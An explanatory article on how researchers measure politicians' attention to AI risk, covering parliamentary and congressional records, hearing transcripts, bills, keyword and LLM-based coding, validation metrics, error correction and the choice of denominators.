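# Measuring politicians' attention to AI risk through parliamentary records, speeches and hearings

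## What is being measured, and in which records

Researchers, journalists and campaigners try to tell how seriously politicians take the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) by counting and classifying what they say and write in public. They use speeches in parliament, questions in committee hearings, manifestos, press releases, social media posts and bills. Most of the detailed evidence comes from the United States and the United Kingdom. People who use the results usually want to know what politicians believe or will do next, which is harder to measure than what they say in public.

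Take a member of the US Congress who has never mentioned in public that AI might cause human extinction. Such members are easy to find. For *What Washington says about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one researcher had a language model search the web for every member's statements on AI. For 151 members, in a Congress of 535 seats, the search turned up no substantial quotation about AI of any kind. The silence of any one of them could mean several things:

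- The member has not come across the argument. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimated that 80–85% of the UK parliamentarians she met for the campaign group ControlAI were only somewhat familiar with AI.
- The member knows the argument and rejects it. One parliamentarian told her that if a company built a system with unacceptable risks, its board would stop it.
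- The member is worried and keeps quiet. When ControlAI first showed its campaign statement to a number of staffers and MPs, they predicted that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it, as García Martínez (2026), in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, recalls.
- The member is busy with other work. A UK MP typically has three to five staff, many of them occupied with constituents' problems.

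A dataset records the same zero for each of these people and for a member who spoke but whose remark the search missed.

### Attention, position and private belief

Attention, which political scientists also call salience, is how much of a politician's or legislature's recorded speech or activity is about a subject, regardless of the views expressed. A position is what a politician publicly says about the subject, for example that governments should restrict AI. Private belief is what the politician thinks, whether or not they say it. Each can change without the others changing.

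A politician's recorded position can change without any sign that the politician has changed their mind, as happened with Rep. Dave Min, a California Democrat. At a House roundtable in April 2026, he warned that if Congress did not deal with the challenges of AI there would be "a revolution on our hands", and his staff posted an account of the meeting online (Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026)). A reporter compiling NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* classified him as "critical" because of that remark and wrote to ask whether he agreed. Min replied with a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" and then listed some concerns. The reporter moved him to "mixed", though he may well have held both views throughout. About a dozen Democrats were moved out of "critical" in this way, after communications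 staff called and wrote to object to the label.

Attention to AI risk can also rise without politicians taking a position on it. In December 2025 Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he had received an unsolicited book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by an author he had never heard of, and had read only the introduction. He asked two professors to rate from one to ten their concern about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across nearly all intellectual tasks, and then asked whether he should build a bunker. The exchange, recorded in the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), counts as attention to extinction risk by any measure, but it is hard to infer Swayne's own view from it. His support for an amendment to a UK bill is better evidence of a position. He was one of 11 MPs who co-sponsored the amendment,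 which was framed around catastrophic AI risk, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Belief leaves the fewest traces. Rep. Seth Magaziner told NOTUS that in 2023 Nancy Pelosi, who had just given up the leadership of the House Democrats, described AI to him as the most important issue Congress would face. No official record includes that conversation, and the only evidence is Magaziner's recollection, which doesn't specify which aspect of AI she had in mind. A strong belief also doesn't necessarily lead to attention. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. The poll covered voters, but politicians could show the same gap between belief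 and attention.

Ministers can word a statement so that it commits them to very little. Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister for AI, said in a reply that loss of control over AI "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". The House of Lords Library quoted the reply in its briefing for a debate in January 2026. In it, Narayan takes a position on how closely to watch the problem but doesn't say how likely he thinks it is.

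### AI risk and catastrophic AI risk

AI risk is any harm that people attribute to AI, from deepfakes and job loss to the loss of human control. Catastrophic AI risk is the subset involving mass harm, including human extinction, AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI systems. There is no agreed line between the two. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey on national security by the Institute for Security and Technology, defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 million people. Politicians who talk about disaster rarely give a number, so whoever codes the speech has to judge whether it refers to catastrophic risk.

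Members at the roundtable that Min attended raised the whole range of concerns. One worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, another about AI-generated pornography of real people, and a third about energy use and the climate. Rep. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Of these four concerns, only Crane's is about catastrophic risk. Min's "revolution" is harder to classify, since he could have meant unemployment.

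Some serious harms from AI are not catastrophic in this sense. Foushee and Thompson (2026) wrote to OpenAI and Google DeepMind about reports linking their chatbots to shootings and suicides. Lofgren (2026), opening a House hearing, raised the thousands of non-consensual sexual images that the chatbot Grok had generated. These passages belong in a count of AI risk but not in a count of catastrophic risk. Ethan Mollick, one of the professors Swayne questioned, told the committee that near-term harms and existential risk "tend to be different conversations".

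A plain count of the word "AI" measures neither of these things, because politicians mention AI for many reasons unrelated to harm from it. For example, ArcaMax carried a report of US representatives citing the AI race with China to argue for more coal production and for waiving environmental rules on mineral refineries. Such speeches raise the count even though they are not about AI risk.

Narrower search terms still return ambiguous remarks and miss relevant ones. At a House hearing in June 2025, Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and described a "rogue AI army" that had broken loose from human control (U.S. Congress, 2025). He called it a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, then argued that China must not dominate the technology. A search for "AGI" would find his remarks, but a reader would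 still have to decide whether he feared AI escaping human control or China dominating it. A search for "extinction" or "superintelligence" would miss Crane's question, which contains neither word. Better search terms and coding rules reduce both kinds of error but don't eliminate them.

### Official reports of debates

Hansard is the official report of the UK Parliament, and several other parliaments use the same name for theirs. *Unfit for Hansard?* (Feldman, 2025) quotes the definition in Erskine May, the standard guide to UK parliamentary procedure, which describes a "substantially" verbatim report that leaves out repetitions and redundancies and corrects obvious mistakes, but omits nothing that adds to the meaning. Counting speeches that mention AI is therefore somewhat safer than counting words, because trimming a repeated phrase lowers the word count but should not remove every mention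 of AI from a speech about it.

Members have some say over the text after they have spoken. Jack Homer, Hansard's editor, says in the House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) that his staff silently fix an error such as an MP saying that a constituent turns 100 tomorrow when it is really the day after. They refuse to fix a small slip in a question if the minister has answered on those terms, because the reply would no longer make sense. Ministers have had a formal corrections procedure since the House approved one in 2007, according to the House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Correcting the record*. Other members later gained the right to submit written corrections of factual errors, which the Speaker announced in a statement on Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th April 2024* (2024). A footnote now marks each of these corrections.

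Removing remarks from the record entirely is rarer. Feldman cites a Speaker who in 2008 ordered two heckles removed from the permanent record, and *You Can't Print that in Hansard* (2023) documents expungements in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Practice also differs between the chamber and committees. Under the Parliament of Australia's *Hansard Mission Statement*, editors may make chamber speeches more readable but should largely keep committee witnesses' exact words.

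The US Congressional Record mixes speech with text that nobody spoke. According to GovInfo, the federal government's publishing site, the House section includes words that members inserted or appended as well as those spoken on the floor. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice* sets out the rules. Members may make only technical, grammatical and typographical corrections to what they said, but with permission to "revise and extend" they can add new material. At the start of each Congress, the House also grants every member general permission to place undelivered speeches and outside documents in a part of the Record called Extensions of Remarks. The Record omits interruptions by members whom the chair has not recognised.

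Those rules can distort a word count in several ways. When a member substantively revises a speech, the House prints it as delivered and then prints the revised version separately, so the same argument can appear twice. An inserted article may be someone else's work. The House marks inserted text with a different typeface, but a researcher who strips the formatting to make the files searchable loses that mark. The Senate has used a bullet symbol instead, but the Congressional Research Service (2001) noted that with unanimous consent senators could have undelivered remarks printed as if they had spoken them, with nothing on the page to distinguish them from delivered speech.

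Members, or even their staff, did not necessarily write the text they insert. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran submitted documents through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and estimated that AI had generated 25% of those from a recent three-month period. The estimate depends on one commercial detector, but even half that share would weaken the idea that inserted text shows a politician has thought about a subject.

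### Committee transcripts

UK committees publish transcripts before correcting them. The record of Swayne's questions carries a notice that neither members nor witnesses have had the chance to correct it, and that they have 14 days to do so. Two researchers who download the transcript of the same session a month apart may therefore have slightly different texts.

US House rules require hearing transcripts to be substantially verbatim, with only technical corrections. Committees usually publish them but are not strictly required to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings*. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which gathered details of 32,697 congressional hearings from 1997 to January 2024, warns that a transcript can take months or even years to appear. It had no transcripts from the House Energy and Commerce Committee for 2021 and 2022, when video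 took priority during the pandemic. The delay matters for a subject that changes as fast as AI, because an apparent fall in hearings in the most recent year may only reflect transcripts that have not been published yet.

A hearing transcript also contains several kinds of text. According to AI Analytics' *GovInfo Congressional Hearings*, these include opening statements by the chair and other members, each witness's spoken summary, the longer written statement behind it, the questions and answers, and letters and written replies that arrive after the hearing. A witness's warning about AI can therefore appear twice in a transcript even if no politician repeats it. Committee staff may also draft the follow-up questions that appear under politicians' names (Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*). Witnesses edit transcripts too. EPA's *Frequent Questions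 about Congressional Transcripts and Testimony Statements* describes agency officials editing a transcript "for clarification" before it goes back to the committee for printing, which sounds looser than the House rule.

Committees decide what a hearing is about and whom to invite. House rules give each member five minutes to question each witness, so a member who spends all five on chip exports leaves no remarks about extinction in the record.

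### Manifestos, members' own statements and bills

Party leaderships control manifestos, which state one position for hundreds of candidates and leave out whatever those candidates disagree about. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful AI models. The House of Lords Library noted that the government had published no such legislation by January 2026. A pledge is good evidence of a party's position when it was written, but weaker evidence of ministers' priorities in office.

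Press releases, open letters and social media posts come from a member's own office. Members can publish them without being called to speak, so these sources cover members who rarely get floor time. However, no clerk checks the text, and the office leaves out whatever it would rather not publicise and can delete posts later. A single item may also give a one-sided picture of a member's views. For example, Sen. Bernie Sanders sponsored a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres, but also said in the caption of a video he posted that AI is not inherently bad.

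Bills differ from speeches in that a single short one can state a very strong position and add almost nothing to a word count. On 3 September 2026 Sanders announced legislation for a permanent ban on superintelligence (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). Sponsors decide what goes into a bill, and colleagues can add or withdraw their names as cosponsors. Sponsorship does not always mean agreement, because members of the US House sometimes introduce a measure "by request", on behalf of someone else, and the Record notes when they do. Sponsorship records also omit members who agree with a bill but never sign it.

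### What happens outside the record

None of these sources directly records party meetings, conversations in corridors or private briefings. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings on superintelligence, 126 of them to UK parliamentarians in person and the rest to staff alone. Hansard reports proceedings of Parliament, so it contains none of these briefings. The list of supporters of ControlAI's statement did become public. It had passed 100 names by February 2026, and Fortune (2026) put it above 125 in July.

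In the first 70 or so briefings, about one lawmaker in three signed when asked. These figures come from the campaign group that ran the briefings and cover only lawmakers who had agreed to meet. The views of the two-thirds who did not sign are harder to measure. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are polite and will not tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time, so even the visitor may not know what they thought.

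### Whose views, and what the measures are for

Political scientists call the people under study elites, a term that here covers legislators, ministers, party leaders and senior staff. Ministers speak for the government and have the support of the civil service. Tom Goldsmith, a senior Commons clerk, gave the Procedure Committee that reason for holding ministers to a stricter standard of correction than backbenchers. It is also a reason not to read a minister's answer as a personal view. Staff draft questions, attend briefings and argue with reporters over labels, but the official report of a debate does not show which words were theirs.

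A measure that serves one purpose may be useless for another. Anyone forecasting legislation needs to know the positions of those who control the legislative timetable, and Labour's unfulfilled pledge shows that even a firm position may not be enough to predict a law. Voters and journalists who want to hold representatives to account can rely on public positions alone, because politicians answer for their public record whatever they think in private. Coverage is limited, though, as NOTUS found enough material to classify only 256 members of Congress.

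Campaigners deciding whom to approach need a measure closer to what politicians privately believe. García Martínez recommends searching Hansard for a parliamentarian's past remarks before a meeting, and she began by looking for people with a known interest in AI. This was slow and limited how many people she could reach. Cold approaches to everyone else worked better than she expected, which suggests that the public record was a poor guide to who was willing to listen.

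## Turning transcripts into a measure

To get a figure from transcripts, researchers collect the speeches, split them into units, remove procedural text, search for candidate passages, classify them, check a sample by hand and divide the result by a total. Their choices at each step can change the answer. In the University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, Ajda Pretnar Žagar describes the choices behind one such study, including the ones that didn't work. She expected to need only a few lines of code to show how members of the British Parliament talk about AI, but half a year later she and her colleagues were only beginning to make sense of the debates.

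### Collecting and splitting the speeches

The Helsinki researchers started from an existing collection of UK speeches from 2015 to July 2022 and kept the 1,025 that contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". To extend the data to April 2024, they retrieved Hansard debates with either term in the title, which added 501 speeches. A new group of sentences about the risks of AI appeared in the updated data. Pretnar Žagar links it to the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in November 2023. She may be right, but the selection rule had also changed. Members are more likely to discuss the risks of AI in a debate about AI than when they mention it once in a debate about hospitals, so some of the increase could come from the new rule.

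Researchers also need to know who is speaking. For *Framing Migration* (2025), a study of how UK and US legislators talk about migrants, Hansard's data service supplied only ID numbers and titles such as "Lord Hunt of Kings Heath". The researchers used a small language model to extract each member's party from Wikipedia, so any mistake it made would credit a speech to the wrong party. In US hearing transcripts, capital letters usually signal a new speaker, but Hiray and colleagues found that missing dividers and inconsistent capitalisation make automatic splitting by speaker unreliable. If the split fails, a witness's warning can be attributed to the member who asked the question.

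A researcher can count speeches, sentences or something in between. The Helsinki team switched from speeches to sentences because many members mentioned AI only as an example, and the rest of the speech could skew the results. This made close reading harder, and the team had to keep going back to the full speeches to understand the sentences. Counting single sentences would also miss part of a remark such as "Experts are worried about AI. Some of them think it could kill everyone", since the second sentence doesn't contain the keyword. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) instead used each sentence that contained one of 32 keywords, together with the three sentences on either side of it.

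Parliamentary speech is full of phrases that have nothing to do with the subject. Terms of address such as "the hon. Lord" and "noble Lady" cluttered the first word cloud from the Helsinki data, so the team added them to a list of words to ignore. Before coding speeches from 33 parliaments, Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, removed whole contributions that were procedural or came from the chair. Names are harder to deal with. Some sentences that Hiray and colleagues found with energy-related keywords only named a committee or someone's position. A search for AI would likewise match "The Minister for AI will reply shortly."

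### Searching with a dictionary

Few parliamentary speeches are about AI, so researchers often begin with a dictionary, a fixed list of search terms. A dictionary search takes very little computing power, and anyone who runs the same list on the same transcripts will get the same result.

A keyword search only matches strings of letters. In a debate about farming, "AI" may stand for avian influenza or artificial insemination. A search that ignores capitals will also match the French "j'ai" ("I have"), which would outnumber the real mentions in any count from the Canadian House of Commons. One that ignores word boundaries will match "said" and "Ukraine". Searching for "AI" as a whole word in capitals removes most of these errors, and reading a few hundred matches will usually reveal the rest.

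Some matches do refer to artificial intelligence but contain very little about it. The Helsinki data spiked in 2018, with more than 250 speeches, partly because of a debate on a report by a House of Lords committee on AI. But AI had also become a catchphrase, and one MP listed it alongside machine learning and "the internet of things and so on".

A dictionary also misses speeches that, like Crane's question, discuss the risk without using any of the listed terms. Members may say "these systems", "the technology" or "ChatGPT" instead. A longer list catches more of these speeches but also brings in more irrelevant ones. Hiray and colleagues began with four words about energy and extended the list to 100 with Word2Vec, a program that scores words as similar when they appear in similar contexts. The longer list narrowed more than two million sentences to about 160,000. The researchers read 1,000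 of those and found that 291 were irrelevant. Chueri and Törnberg deliberately used a broad list, reasoning that a later step can remove a false match but can't recover a speech that the search missed.

### Classifying the matches

Topic models, supervised classifiers and large language models (LLMs) can all sort the matches, and they differ in how much work people have to do beforehand.

A topic model doesn't require the researcher to define categories in advance. The software groups words that tend to occur in the same texts, and the researcher decides what each group is about. The Helsinki team used a related technique, in which software turned each sentence into a list of numbers and then clustered similar sentences. The sentences didn't separate neatly, so the team set the number of clusters at four, and the results centred on healthcare, data protection, Brexit and industry. A different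 number would have given different clusters. These methods take little effort and are useful for exploring an unfamiliar collection, but they tend to miss rare subjects. Catastrophic risk, for example, is unlikely to get its own topic if only one speech in a thousand is about it.

A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, then applies the same labels to the remaining texts. Most of the work is in the labelling. Two people independently labelled each of Hiray and colleagues' 1,000 sentences, and a third settled the disagreements. The resulting classifiers were better at telling whether a sentence was about energy than whether the speaker favoured fossil fuels. Supervised classifiers often learn the vocabulary of a subject and miss what the speaker thinks about it. The classifier in *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026),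 for example, would assign a social democrat's speech to a right-wing party because the speech contained the word "immigration", even if it was positive about immigration. In the same way, a classifier trained on speeches in which "superintelligence" nearly always accompanies a warning could label a pitch for investment as a warning.

In LLM coding, the researcher writes instructions, much as they would for a research assistant, and the model applies them to each text. This requires no training examples, though the researcher still needs some hand-coded texts to check the results. It is also fast. Chueri and Törnberg's model coded their 19,411 candidate speeches in two days in July 2026. Price can affect the choice of model. Kostikova and colleagues ran their full analysis on open models partly because GPT-5 would have cost too much.

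LLMs handle context better than word lists, but they still sometimes attribute a view to a speaker who is attacking it. Suppose an MP says, "The doomsters tell us that AI will kill us all. What nonsense." A word list will count that as a speech about extinction, which is correct when measuring attention, but an LLM might also record the MP as worried. Kostikova and colleagues looked for this error in 479 passages since 2015 that their models had classified as hostile to migrants. They found it in 7.9% of the passages, and it accounted for most of the clear errors, which totalled 11.3%.

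Translation can change the meaning of a speech before anyone classifies it. The German "Sicherheit" and the Spanish "seguridad" can each mean either safety or security, so anyone translating "KI-Sicherheit" into English has to decide whether the speaker meant protection against accidents or against attackers. Chueri and Törnberg avoided this problem by giving the model each speech in its original language. Even then, a model may not apply the same standard in every language. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared LLMs with German parties using the Wahl-O-Mat, an online voting guide, and found that the models' political leanings depended on the language of the conversation. The study didn't test how well models classify speeches, but its result is a good reason to check accuracy separately in each language.

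### Checking against human coders

To check a method, researchers have people code a sample of the same texts and then compare the labels. The main measures are:

- **Precision**, the share of flagged texts that are truly relevant: true positives / (true positives + false positives).
- **Recall**, the share of truly relevant texts that the method flags: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).
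- **Specificity**, the share of irrelevant texts that the method correctly leaves unflagged: true negatives / (true negatives + false positives).
- **Cohen's kappa**, the agreement between two coders beyond what chance would produce: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement depends on how often each coder uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

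A method can score well on some of these and still be useless for a rare subject. In an invented example, a parliament produces 100,000 speeches, of which 100 are about catastrophic AI risk, and a classifier has 90% recall and 99% specificity. It flags 90 of the 100 relevant speeches and 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 speeches. Precision is 90 / 1,089, or about 8%. The classifier agrees with the human coders on 99% of speeches, but kappa is only about 0.15, because chance alone would produce agreement on 98.8% of them.

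Now suppose a dictionary first narrows the pool to 1,700 speeches, which include 95 of the 100 relevant ones. The same classifier flags about 86 of the 95 and about 16 of the other 1,605. Precision rises to about 84%, and kappa within the pool rises to about 0.86. Overall recall falls to about 86% because the dictionary excluded five relevant speeches before the classifier ran.

This calculation assumes that the classifier is as accurate on the smaller pool, which is optimistic. The pool no longer includes easy cases, such as speeches about potholes, and nearly every speech in it mentions AI. If specificity fell to 95% within the pool, there would be about 80 false positives and precision would be only 52%. Researchers should therefore measure accuracy on the kind of text the classifier will have to sort.

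It is also hard to find what a dictionary has missed. In the example, only five of the 98,300 speeches outside the pool are relevant, so a random sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none. A more practical check is to read a few debates about AI in full and look for relevant passages that the search terms missed, though this won't reveal remarks in debates on other subjects.

Human coders don't always agree on the right answer. The student assistants who labelled passages for Kostikova and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.62 in the first batch with four broad categories, and 0.42 with finer ones. In a second batch, which contained older speeches, the figures were 0.47 and 0.37. Chueri and Törnberg report a kappa of 0.95 between their model and a human coder on whether a speech was relevant, but only 0.68 on a set of deliberately difficult speeches. A study of catastrophic risk would have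 many difficult cases, such as Min's "revolution".

Kostikova and colleagues also compared methods using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. On their four broad categories, a version of BERT, an older language model, scored 0.49 after training on about 2,000 labelled passages. GPT-5 scored 0.71 with written instructions and a few examples. The human coders, each compared with the consensus of the others, averaged 0.78.

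### Correcting for known errors

If researchers know how often a method makes mistakes, they can correct the total without finding the individual errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The flagged speeches are a mixture of relevant ones that the method caught and irrelevant ones that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

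Solving this for the true share gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the invented example, the flagged share without the dictionary is 1,089 / 100,000, or 0.01089. The formula gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, or 100 speeches in 100,000, which is the true number.

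The formula works this well because the example supplies the exact error rates. In practice, researchers have to estimate them from hand-coded texts, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. If they estimated specificity at 99.1% instead of 99%, the formula would give 212 speeches, and at 98.9% it would give minus 12. Estimating specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, would require hand-coding about 38,000 irrelevant speeches.

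Narrowing the pool with a dictionary makes the correction much more stable. The same two mistakes about specificity would then give 97 and 93 speeches. With the exact error rates, the formula gives 95 speeches instead of 100 because it can't recover the five that the dictionary missed.

Several recent papers, most of them about using LLMs to grade other AI systems, describe further ways for the correction to fail, and the arithmetic is the same for speeches:

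- If the flagged share is lower than the false positive rate, the estimate is negative, which is meaningless, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero.
- If recall and specificity add up to barely more than 1, the method is little better than guessing. The formula then divides by a number close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable.
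- If the method flags nothing, there is nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which this happened and concludes that a near-zero rate from a detector with low recall says little about the true rate. A count of zero from a weak search is likewise poor evidence that no politician raised the subject.
- The hand-coded sample may be too small. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 hand-checked cases for each of the two groups it compared. The correction cut the difference between the groups from 11 percentage points to 3, with a margin of error that included zero.

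The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same throughout the collection. When an LLM does the coding, they often aren't.

### Bias in LLM coding

In Kostikova and colleagues' study, models sometimes mistook views a speaker was criticising for the speaker's own, and these errors affected some parties more than others. Two of the models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.3-70B, too often classified Green and Left party speakers as hostile to migrants, mostly because those speakers were criticising hostile views. A study of AI risk could go wrong in the same way if members of one party tended to quote warnings about extinction to mock them.

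Telling the model which party a speaker belongs to can introduce another bias. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian manifestos and varied the party name attached to each. Four LLMs from OpenAI and Meta were 14 percentage points more likely to label a statement positive when it carried the Greens' name than when it carried no name, and 16 points less likely when it carried the name of the far-right Freedom Party. Human coders in an earlier experiment also reacted to those two names, but the LLMs reacted to the names of the centre-left and centre-right parties as well.

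The obvious remedy is to hide the party, as Chueri and Törnberg did, and as Kostikova and colleagues also did. This may not fully work, because politicians' words can reveal their party. The classifier in *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* identified the party of 89% of speakers after combining the results for all their speeches, though a single speech would reveal less. Models may also have political leanings that make them treat parties differently. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) tested LLMs on motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments and found centre-left leanings and a bias against right-wing conservative parties. To check whether these leanings affect coding, a researcher can compare error rates across parties.

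Some models also classify strong opinions as milder than they are. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) had three small open models classify tweets about abortion. Human coders judged that 67.5% of the tweets opposed abortion, but the models classified only 27.9% to 43.9% that way because they labeled many opposing tweets neutral. Kostikova and colleagues found a similar tendency in much larger models, which overused the label for passages that took no side. If the same thing happened with speeches about AI, a study would undercount worried politicians, especially those who expressed their worry indirectly.

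High accuracy doesn't guarantee a reliable measure. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling, 2025) tested four models on 2,459 YouTube comments, using five versions of the instructions. Most combinations of model and instructions were 84% or 85% accurate at deciding whether a comment was rational, but they gave very different estimates of how many comments were rational. The models also agreed with each other more than with the human coders, so taking a majority vote among several models is a weak safeguard. When Kostikova and colleagues tried it with three models, the vote was wrong 1,112 times, and in two-thirds of those cases all three models were wrong.

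Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors lead to a false conclusion. They repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 LLMs and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, for example about differences between parties. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. The risk ranged from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65%, with some models, for classifying ideology and framing, which are closer to what a study of politicians needs. Missed effects were more common than false ones. A dishonest researcher could have produced a statistically significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed by picking a convenient model and wording of the instructions.

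Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a correction that doesn't depend on constant error rates. In one of their simulations, labels that were 90% accurate gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their solution is to have experts code a random sample and use it to adjust the rest. Each text starts with a prediction of what the experts would say, based on the LLM's label. For the texts that experts did code, the researcher adds a correction:

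corrected value = prediction + (expert label − prediction) / probability of selection

If experts code 100 of 10,000 speeches at random, each speech has a 0.01 probability of selection, so each correction counts 100 times to account for the speeches that nobody checked. The method works no matter how biased the LLM is, as long as the researcher knows each speech's probability of selection and none is zero. When the subject is rare, a simple random sample may contain hardly any relevant speeches, so it makes sense to sample more heavily from those the dictionary or the LLM flagged.

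Kostikova and colleagues tried this on their German data, using about a fifth of their human labels for the correction and all of them as the benchmark. For their finer categories, the correction cut the typical error in each decade's share from about 9 percentage points to 4. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, however, such corrections reduced false positives to an acceptable level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no LLM kept false positives to around 10%. The corrections apply only to totals and trends, so they can't fix an LLM's score for an individual member of Congress.

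### Choosing a denominator

Even a perfect count needs a denominator, and the researcher's choice of denominator can determine whether measured attention rises or falls. In another invented example, members of a parliament make 100,000 speeches a year. In the second year, members talk about AI more, and a few start raising catastrophic risk repeatedly.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
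| Speeches about catastrophic AI risk | 100 | 150 | Up by half |
| Share of all 100,000 speeches | 0.10% | 0.15% | Up by half |
| Share of AI speeches (1,000, then 2,000) | 10% | 7.5% | Down by a quarter |
| Share of the 500 members who spoke (40, then 30) | 8% | 6% | Down by a quarter |

Depending on the measure used, a campaigner could truthfully report that attention to catastrophic risk had risen by half, and a sceptic that it had fallen by a quarter. The share of all speeches comes closest to measuring attention. The share of AI speeches shows what members choose to talk about once AI comes up. The share of speakers shows how widely the concern has spread, which matters more to anyone counting potential votes for a bill.

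Each denominator depends on earlier steps. If the transcripts record every interruption as a separate speech, the total number of speeches grows and the share about AI risk shrinks. If a researcher adds "algorithm" to the dictionary, the number of AI speeches grows and the share about catastrophic risk will probably fall, even though no politician has said anything different. The share of speakers changes if the researcher divides by all members instead of only those who spoke. Small denominators also make shares unstable. The Helsinki data for 2015 contained only four documents, so one more speech about risk would have moved that year's share by about 20 percentage points.

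## Speeches in plenary debates

Any member of a chamber can in principle speak in a plenary debate, so the transcripts should show which subjects politicians raise when they have a choice. The simplest measure is how often speakers mention AI.

### Counting mentions

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), part of a yearly series from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts mentions of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries and territories. There were 1,889 mentions in 2024, up 21.3% from 1,557 in 2023 and more than nine times the figure for 2016. Spain had the most in 2024, with 314, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123. The search found none in 18 of the 75 places.

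Those are still the newest figures in the series. The policymaking section of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts laws passed in G20 countries and witnesses at US congressional hearings, but not mentions in legislatures.

The 2025 edition counts a legislative session as one "mention" if the phrase appears in it at least once. (A session here must mean something like a single sitting, since Spain had 314 in a year.) A passing reference in a debate about farming therefore counts as much as a whole day on AI regulation. The count can't rise any further once members mention AI at every sitting, so its maximum is lower for a parliament that sits less often, such as Singapore's.

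Earlier editions counted mentions differently, so combining figures from different editions can give the wrong trend. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) cites the 2024 edition's figures of 1,247 mentions in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023. The 2025 edition gives 1,557 for 2023, which is 28% lower, although Stanford HAI calls the differences from previous totals minor. Comparing the older edition's 2023 figure with the newer edition's 2024 figure would show a 13% fall, whereas mentions rose by 21% when counted consistently.

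Coverage also varies by country. China's National People's Congress meets once a year and doesn't publish full proceedings, so the researchers searched only the premier's annual report on the government's work. The Chinese figure is therefore based on one speech a year, while the Spanish figure covers hundreds of sittings.

Countries whose legislators mention AI more often also tend to pass more laws about it, according to Stanford HAI, although Belgium, Portugal and Russia don't fit the pattern. A legislature that meets often has more opportunities for both, so the correlation doesn't show that talking about AI leads to laws.

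The series also counts mentions of AI without recording what speakers said about it, so the rise in 2024 doesn't show that politicians had become more worried.

### What 33 parliaments said about AI and work

Chueri and Törnberg, two political scientists in Amsterdam, studied what speakers said in 1,514,950 speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries include the UK, the US, Germany, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. The researchers could use only parliaments whose records let them separate individual speeches and identify the speakers, so the countries are not a random sample. They also concentrated on lower houses, so the study provides little evidence about bodies such as the House of Lords or the US Senate.

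A keyword search in each language, covering AI, automation and related technologies, found 19,411 candidate speeches in this collection. A large language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then screened the candidates and kept 5,317 that connected the technology with work. Of these, 3,076 made an explicit connection, such as a claim about jobs, wages or surveillance of employees. The rest made a looser connection, such as a remark about productivity. The model also classified whether each speech presented AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done.

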